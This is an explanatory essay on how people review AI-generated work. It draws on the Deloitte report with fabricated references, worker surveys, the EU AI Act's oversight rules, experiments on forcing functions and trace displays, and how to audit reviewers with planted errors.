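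*Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) describes a Deloitte report that included three academic references that did not exist and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Deloitte delivered the report and a government department published it, so both had approved it. We don't know who signed it off or whether any of them checked a footnote.

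Chris Rudge, an outsider who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors. Cyber Daily reports that he noticed more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues, and Fortune (2025) reports that he then alerted the media.

In early October, a corrected version quietly replaced the original. It removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes and rewrote the reference list. It also disclosed the use of a tool based on GPT-4o, which the July version hadn't mentioned. The department had licensed the tool and hosted it on its own cloud account, according to the passage quoted in Briefly's *Deloitte is giving the Australian government a partial refund*. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte confirmed some footnotes and references were incorrect and refunded over A$97,000. That is about 22% of the contract's value.

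Someone could have caught these errors by looking up the references, without reconstructing the report's argument. At three minutes each, a hundred references would take five hours. Rudge needed almost no effort because he knew the people whose work the report supposedly cited. The firm and the department could each have checked the references, but either nobody did or somebody did it badly.

The case fits the pattern of divided responsibility, but it doesn't prove that either Deloitte or the department was relying on the other to check. We also learn little from it about the report's reasoning. An invented reference is easy to expose and makes a good news story, while a published report that leaves out an important step could go unnoticed. Deleting a false footnote doesn't fix the reasoning either, because any claim that depended on that source needs new evidence or has to be removed too.

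Deloitte paid for part of its mistake, but if errors in such a review led the department to keep a faulty penalty system, most of the harm would fall on welfare recipients, who had no say in how carefully anyone read the report.

### What workers say in surveys

Surveys could show whether this happens in ordinary offices, but their headline figures seem to conflict. In a global survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 66% of employees who use AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. In a UK survey, only 24% said they verify AI answers. But in a US poll, 77% said they review AI-assisted work more carefully.

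Workers who say they "have relied" on unchecked output may have done so only once, so the 66% figure doesn't show that two thirds of workers are careless. If workers each used AI 50 times and checked it 95% of the time, about 92% of them (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) would skip at least one check and have to answer yes.

The 24% has the opposite problem, because it could leave out people who often check. TechRadar's *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* says the figure comes from a survey of 2,000 UK workers, but doesn't give the wording of the question. If respondents had to choose the one thing they usually do with an AI answer, someone who edits it first and verifies it later might not have picked verification. If the question asked whether they always verify, 24% would be impressive. In the same survey, 39% had acted on AI answers that turned out to be inaccurate or unsuitable, which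 leaves out anyone who never found out that the answer was wrong.

The polling firm Censuswide ran the survey for O'Reilly, a company that sells training. The survey also found that 35% of workers had received no AI training or guidance, and an O'Reilly executive recommended training and better verification habits. A sponsor usually decides what to ask and which result to put in the press release, and a training company has little reason to lead with evidence that workers are coping well. KPMG also sells advice on managing AI. Commercial sponsorship doesn't make the numbers false, and the O'Reilly executive's recommendation may be good.

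A third kind of survey asks the people who receive the work. In 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and researchers at Stanford popularised the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. In their survey of US desk workers, 40% said they had received some in the past month. This suggests that senders are leaving the checking to their colleagues, as in the example of the manager and the director.

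A small share of employees could have sent all the workslop (poor work made with AI) that 40% of workers received. If 5% of employees each sent it to a different eight people, 40% would receive some. Recipients also had to guess whether AI had produced the work, and they may be quicker to suspect AI when a document is bad.

The 77% is the figure most favourable to reviewers, but it shows only that they say they are more careful with AI-assisted work, not how careful they are. Someone who barely glances at a colleague's draft but reads an AI-assisted one properly can truthfully say she is more careful, and so can someone who glances once at the first and twice at the second. People also like to describe themselves as careful, which may inflate the figure.

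A worker could use AI every day, read important outputs closely but let trivial ones through, edit before verifying, have received one bad slide deck last month, and be warier of AI drafts than of her colleagues' work. She would fit all four results, so the surveys conflict less than they appear to, but they don't show how many errors she catches. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at least asked about particular tasks, which is more informative than asking whether a person has ever skipped a check.

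### Signing without the time or authority to refuse

A finance director with an hour to sign 40 memos has 90 seconds for each. In that time he can confirm that a memo exists, names a supplier and stays within the budget. His signature then establishes who will answer for the purchase, but it isn't evidence that he followed the reasoning.

More time won't help a reviewer who can't refuse to approve a memo. Suppose he catches 80% of faulty memos, but for three quarters of those, a more senior colleague overrules him or the order deadline forces approval. He stops only 20%. He would look excellent in a test of his judgement, but the company would get almost the same result from a poor reviewer. After being overruled often enough, he would also have little reason to keep looking for faults.

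In the checking rule, d has to be the chance that checking prevents the error, which takes more than finding it. Automatic approval is in one way less misleading than the signature of someone who didn't follow the reasoning, because the record shows that no person approved the change.

European law now tries to address this for some uses. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

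- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

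The Act directly addresses signers who can't say no, by requiring that they have authority and the right to override an output. It is vaguer about signers who lack time. It sets no minimum time per decision, maximum workload or required detection rate, although a court or regulator might decide that giving overseers 90 seconds doesn't count as support. The duty to help people stay aware of automation bias may not achieve much by itself, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions don't prevent it.

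The EU AI Act's human oversight duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The original date for many of these systems was 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has moved it to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The new date covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't* gives recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and border control as examples, and lists human oversight among the postponed duties. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028.

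Choosing a supplier of steel brackets isn't on the list, so Article 14 won't protect the finance director even then. His company will have to decide whether he sees the quotes and what happens when he sends a memo back.

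## What makes reviewers check the reasoning again

The finance director's company could attach the two quotes to every memo, and he might still sign without opening them. Researchers have tried several ways to get reviewers to check more carefully. Some make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Others rearrange the AI's reasoning, ask questions about it, or replace reading with a test or a calculation. A method is useful if reviewers catch more wrong outputs without rejecting many more right ones. Few of the studies measured both effects, and some measured neither.

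### Answering before the AI does

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person think before going on. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. Ghosh and colleagues note that examples from these fields include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and rules that a doctor must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice, testing three designs in an experiment with 199 people. In the first, participants made their own decision, then saw the AI's recommendation and could revise their answer. In the second, they had to wait for the recommendation, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked for it. Participants followed fewer wrong recommendations with these designs than when the AI simply showed its recommendation and an explanation.

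Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The designs were more helpful to people who scored high on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone likes effortful thinking. This is a problem for a company, because the people who most need the interruption may benefit least from it.

Answering first might help the purchasing manager notice the missing freight. If she lists what a supplier comparison needs before she opens the memo, she will probably include delivery costs. If she reads a tidy table of unit prices first, she can easily assume that nothing else needs comparing. She doesn't have to work out the full answer herself, since that would defeat the purpose of using an AI.

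Even a short list takes time. Suppose that time costs $5 per report, and the list raises the share of errors she catches from 20% to 60%. If 4% of reports contain a $500 error, the extra catches are worth 4% × 40% × $500 = $8 per report. If only 1% do, the extra catches are worth $2 per report, and she would do better to skip the list and start reading.

Tests with language models have mostly been done in teaching. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, which compared ways of getting novice programmers to engage with AI-generated code. The most effective method had them reason through the steps before they saw the full code. But the aim was to help them learn, and a professional with thirty documents to review may have less patience for this method.

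In *Critical Thinking with Generative AI*, Zahra, He and colleagues (2026) describe their semester-long applied statistics course, in which the 14 students had to think about a problem alone, then discuss it with ChatGPT, then report how their thinking had changed. The students handed in their chat logs, and part of their mark depended on how well they had used the chatbot. By the end, they scored higher on every dimension of a statistics measure and on eight of nine dimensions of self-reported AI literacy. Their scores on a standard test of critical thinking did not change.

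The study had no comparison group, so any gain in statistics may have come from the course itself. Fourteen students are also too few to rule out a modest gain in critical thinking. More interestingly, after answering on their own, students most often used ChatGPT to validate their work rather than to argue with it. If a student and a chatbot both forget freight, their agreement will make the student more confident without revealing the omission.

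### Making a long trace easier to follow

Designers can also make the AI's reasoning easier to review. Of the nine experienced users surveyed in *When the Chain Breaks*, three said that reasoning traces were too long or had no summary. Four couldn't connect conclusions to their premises because the trace branched off or returned to correct earlier steps. Another noticed that the model "usually forgets the operational logic used earlier".

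Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) show in *RETRACE* how repetitive a trace can be. They asked DeepSeek-R1 how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. About 65% of the steps in its trace repeated or refined earlier work. For a question about how many years passed between two events in a history passage, the figure was 88%.

ReTrace is a tool that uses a second AI model to sort a reasoning trace into phases and summarise each one. Readers see the phases as blocks or along a timeline, and can click through to the original text. Eighteen people tried both displays and the plain text, with a different problem each time. They summarised the model's strategy better with the displays (median score 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1 for plain text) and generally found the work easier. Seventeen of them preferred one of the displays, but they weren't significantly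 faster with either display than with plain text.

Felder and colleagues planted no errors, so their study can't show whether ReTrace helps people catch any. With every version, 16 or 17 of the 18 participants judged correctly whether the AI's answer was right, which the researchers attribute to easy questions. ReTrace also adds a risk, because readers may rely on the second model's summaries. A summary of the bracket memo's trace could leave out "delivery terms differ", the one sentence that mattered.

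*When the Chain Breaks* presents ReasonDiag, a tool that marks reasoning steps that may be wrong and draws lines from each one to the later steps that depend on it. A mathematics student using it on a 97-step trace followed a red line back from the final answer to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. Another user found a baseball statistic that the model had first qualified with "but I'm not sure" and later treated as fact.

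The 16 people who tried ReasonDiag rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. That is encouraging, but nobody did the same tasks without it, and the paper doesn't report what share of the wrong steps people found or how long they took. One participant said that finding the root cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning".

Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran a better test because it included wrong answers and a comparison group. Eighty people checked an AI's solutions to four maths word problems, two of which it had got wrong. One group saw an ordinary reasoning trace, and the other saw self-contained steps that each gave a goal, premises and result. The second group could also click on a step to see which earlier steps it depended on. Both groups could send the AI feedback when they thought it was wrong.

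| | Self-contained steps | Ordinary trace |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1–7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who recognised at least one wrong solution | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |
| Wrong solutions put right after feedback, among those people | 36% | 60% |

People found the new format significantly easier and more useful, but they performed somewhat worse with it on every measure. The groups were small, and Schröppel found no significant difference in judgement or correction.

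The paper doesn't give detection rates, but its figures put limits on them. With the new format, 13 people caught one or both of the wrong solutions they saw, so the group caught between 13 and 26 of 74, or 18% to 35%. But 62% of all the group's judgements were correct, so even if it accepted every right solution, it must have caught about 24% of the wrong ones. That narrows the range to 24% to 35%. The same reasoning gives 36% to 56% for the ordinary trace.

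Length is one likely cause, as Schröppel suggests. The new traces were about three times as long because each step had to repeat the context it needed. They may also have taken longer to read, but the paper doesn't report reading times. Lim and colleagues found a similar mismatch between the formats people liked and the ones that helped them find errors, so asking staff which display they prefer is a poor way for a company to choose one.

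### Judging the plan before the draft

A reviewer can also step in earlier, when the AI has proposed an approach but hasn't carried it out. This is probably easier. The plans for the main tasks in the study by Ghosh and colleagues had six steps, which a person can hold in mind at once, while the drafts ran to as many as 651 words. The reviewer also isn't looking at a finished memo that seems fine, and changing a plan wastes less work than redoing a draft.

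The plan for the bracket memo was to collect unit prices, multiply them by quantity and rank the totals. A manager who asks what else she will have to pay for could spot in seconds that the plan omits freight, but only if she knows freight can be extra. Some plans are also too vague to reveal such a gap. "Compare the total cost from each supplier" is a good step, but the AI could still leave out freight when carrying it out, so a manager who approves the plan still needs to check the result.

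Ghosh and colleagues' interviews with 12 people suggest that showing a plan isn't enough to get people to review it. Only four people started with the plan, while five went mainly to the draft and three used the plan for occasional reference. Seven didn't look at the source material until the AI's work was in front of them. The study didn't test early review, because participants saw both the plan and the draft before giving any verdict. To get people to review the plan, a product probably has to hold back the draft, as Claude Code does when it presents a plan for approval.

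### Questions and counterarguments

The main experiment by Ghosh and colleagues tested whether questions about a plan make people review it better. Each of the 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error: an inappropriate step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps. Each error carried over into the draft for that task.

After a first look, one group had to choose a step and say what the AI must have assumed to include it. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. Others did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it identified the planted error.

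People who answered the assumptions question accepted the fewest faulty outputs, and those who answered the what-if question accepted the most. That was the only significant difference in overreliance. The paper concludes that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance", but people who answered it didn't accept significantly fewer faulty outputs than the control group. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they rejected sound work, so there is no sign that the questions made people reject too much.

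A statistical model in an appendix makes the result harder to trust. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the model ranks the groups in exactly the opposite order, with the assumptions group the least accurate. Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent. People were also less accurate on tasks with errors in the raw results, but more accurate on them in the model.

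The simplest explanation is that someone swapped the codes for right and wrong answers in one of the analyses. The last column shows what the adjusted figures would be if the mistake was in the model.

| | Adjusted accuracy as published | Adjusted accuracy if the coding was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions question | 33% | 67% |
| Both questions | 42% | 58% |
| No question | 52% | 48% |
| What-if question | 58% | 42% |

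The assumptions question may well have helped if the last column is right, but it may have done harm if the published column is right. The paper doesn't mention the discrepancy, so for now the paper is weak evidence for either view.

The interviews at least show how such a question could work. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to begin checking. When asked about assumptions, they went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information that wasn't in the source material. Others reopened sources they had barely looked at. A similar question about the bracket memo ("what does this table assume about the cost of each bracket?") is almost a direct question about the freight.

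Researchers use "tools for thought" to mean AI designed to make people think more, often by criticising its own suggestions. In *It Makes You Think* (2025), Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues added short critiques and alternatives to an AI's suggestions in a shortlisting task with 24 participants. They concluded that the critiques can prompt critical thinking, but this doesn't show how many bad suggestions people would have caught. How helpful people find a tool is also a poor guide to whether they catch errors. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, but they weren't significantly better at spotting errors.

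If most memos are sound and the AI objects to every one, readers may reject good work, as some did with two-sided explanations, or learn to ignore the objections. A critic that objects only when it has found a specific problem would be more useful, but it would have to be good at finding errors.

### Checks that don't depend on reading

A reviewer can catch some faults without following the reasoning, by calculating the answer another way, looking up a source or running a test. These checks are less tiring than close reading, and persuasive prose doesn't make them less reliable.

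Where the manager starts her check matters a lot, however. Recalculating the totals in the memo's table would only confirm them. Adding up everything each supplier would charge, using the quotes, takes only a little longer and catches the error. It would also catch other missing charges, such as a setup fee, without her having to guess which one the AI forgot.

Looking up sources is a good way to catch invented references like those in the Deloitte report, but it wouldn't have helped with the bracket memo, whose figures all matched the quotes. Automated tests suit code and spreadsheets, where a company can write a test once and run it on every change. One useful test compares the AI's result with something that already exists, such as last year's invoice from Northfield. If the new total is several thousand dollars lower than usual for a similar order, someone should find out why.

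AI tools can do some of this checking. ReasonDiag looks up a trace's factual claims on the web and turns its logical steps into formulas that a program can test. It flags any step that doesn't strictly follow from its premises, including one that relies on an unstated assumption. In principle, that could catch the leap from "lower price" to "lower cost".

Checking is difficult because sound arguments are full of small leaps. The researchers tested the checker on 13 traces with about 90 checkable sentences each. On average, it flagged 80% of the faulty sentences in a trace, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. A simpler approach, asking GPT-5 whether each sentence was wrong, caught 66% of the faulty sentences, and 43% of its flags were correct.

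Suppose that 10 of the 90 sentences in a trace are faulty. At the average rates, ReasonDiag would flag about 26 sentences, 8 correctly and 18 falsely, and would miss two faults. The reader would have 26 sentences to check instead of 90, but might not check the rest. These figures describe only the checker, and nobody has measured how many faults people catch when they use it. Companies that let an automatic check replace routine approvals, as Anthropic has done, need to know that check's error rates even more, because no person sees what it lets through.

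### An audit with planted errors

A company can measure its own reviewers the same way researchers do. Suppose the purchasing department puts one known error in each of 30 AI-written memos and mixes them into the normal work. If reviewers catch 12 of the 30 errors, their detection rate is 40%.

With only 30 errors, chance could have moved that figure a long way. A common formula for a 95% interval, called the Wilson interval, is

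[D + z²/2n ± z × √(D(1 − D)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where D is the observed detection rate, n is the number of planted errors and z is 1.96. With D at 0.4 and n at 30, the interval runs from about 25% to 58%. So the manager who ran the audit can be fairly sure that her department misses a lot of errors like these, but she can't say whether it catches a quarter of them or more than half.

She also can't judge most remedies with an audit of this size. If reviewers start listing what a comparison needs before they read it, and then catch 18 of 30 errors in a second audit, the detection rate has risen from 40% to 60%, but a difference this large could easily be luck (p is about 0.11). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size, she would need roughly 100 planted errors in each round. Individual scores are even less reliable. A reviewer who catches two of five errors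 also scores 40%, but the interval runs from 12% to 77%, so ranking staff by these scores would be unfair.

The audit should also track how often reviewers flag sound memos. Suppose they originally flagged 10% of sound memos, and after a stern training course they catch 60% of errors but also flag 26% of sound memos. Their d′ has fallen from 1.03 to 0.90, so they have become more suspicious without getting better at telling sound memos from faulty ones. If 5% of memos are faulty, then for every 100 memos they catch one more error and send back about 15 more sound memos.

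The result can depend heavily on which errors are planted. A department that catches 12 of 15 contradictions and none of 15 omissions scores 40%, and so does one that catches six of each. Only the second has much chance of noticing an omission such as missing freight. The manager should therefore count each type of error separately and plant errors based on mistakes the AI has made. Even then, the people who plant the errors can only use kinds they have thought of.

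Planted errors don't show how often the AI itself makes mistakes. To estimate that, someone has to check a random sample of approved memos thoroughly against the quotes. If a careful check of 60 approved memos finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 5% (the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of memos checked). Combining the two audits gives an estimate of the error rate before review. If 3% of memos are still faulty after review and reviewers catch 40% of planted errors, then about 3% ÷ 0.6 = 5% were faulty to begin with, assuming real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones.

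Reviewers who know about an audit will probably read more carefully while it lasts, so the measured rate may be higher than in an ordinary week. The extra care could be a benefit if the audits continue. Planted errors also make faults less rare. In the experiments by Becker and colleagues, people found more of the rare targets when extra ones were mixed in. If the manager tells reviewers afterwards what they missed, they also get feedback, which ordinary work seldom provides. In Shaw and Nave's third study, feedback combined with small payments helped people reject more of the wrong advice.

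Preparing 30 believable errors at 20 minutes each would take ten hours. Someone also has to keep a list of the memos that contain them. In this example, reviewers approve 18 of the faulty memos, and the company has to withdraw all 18 before anybody places an order.
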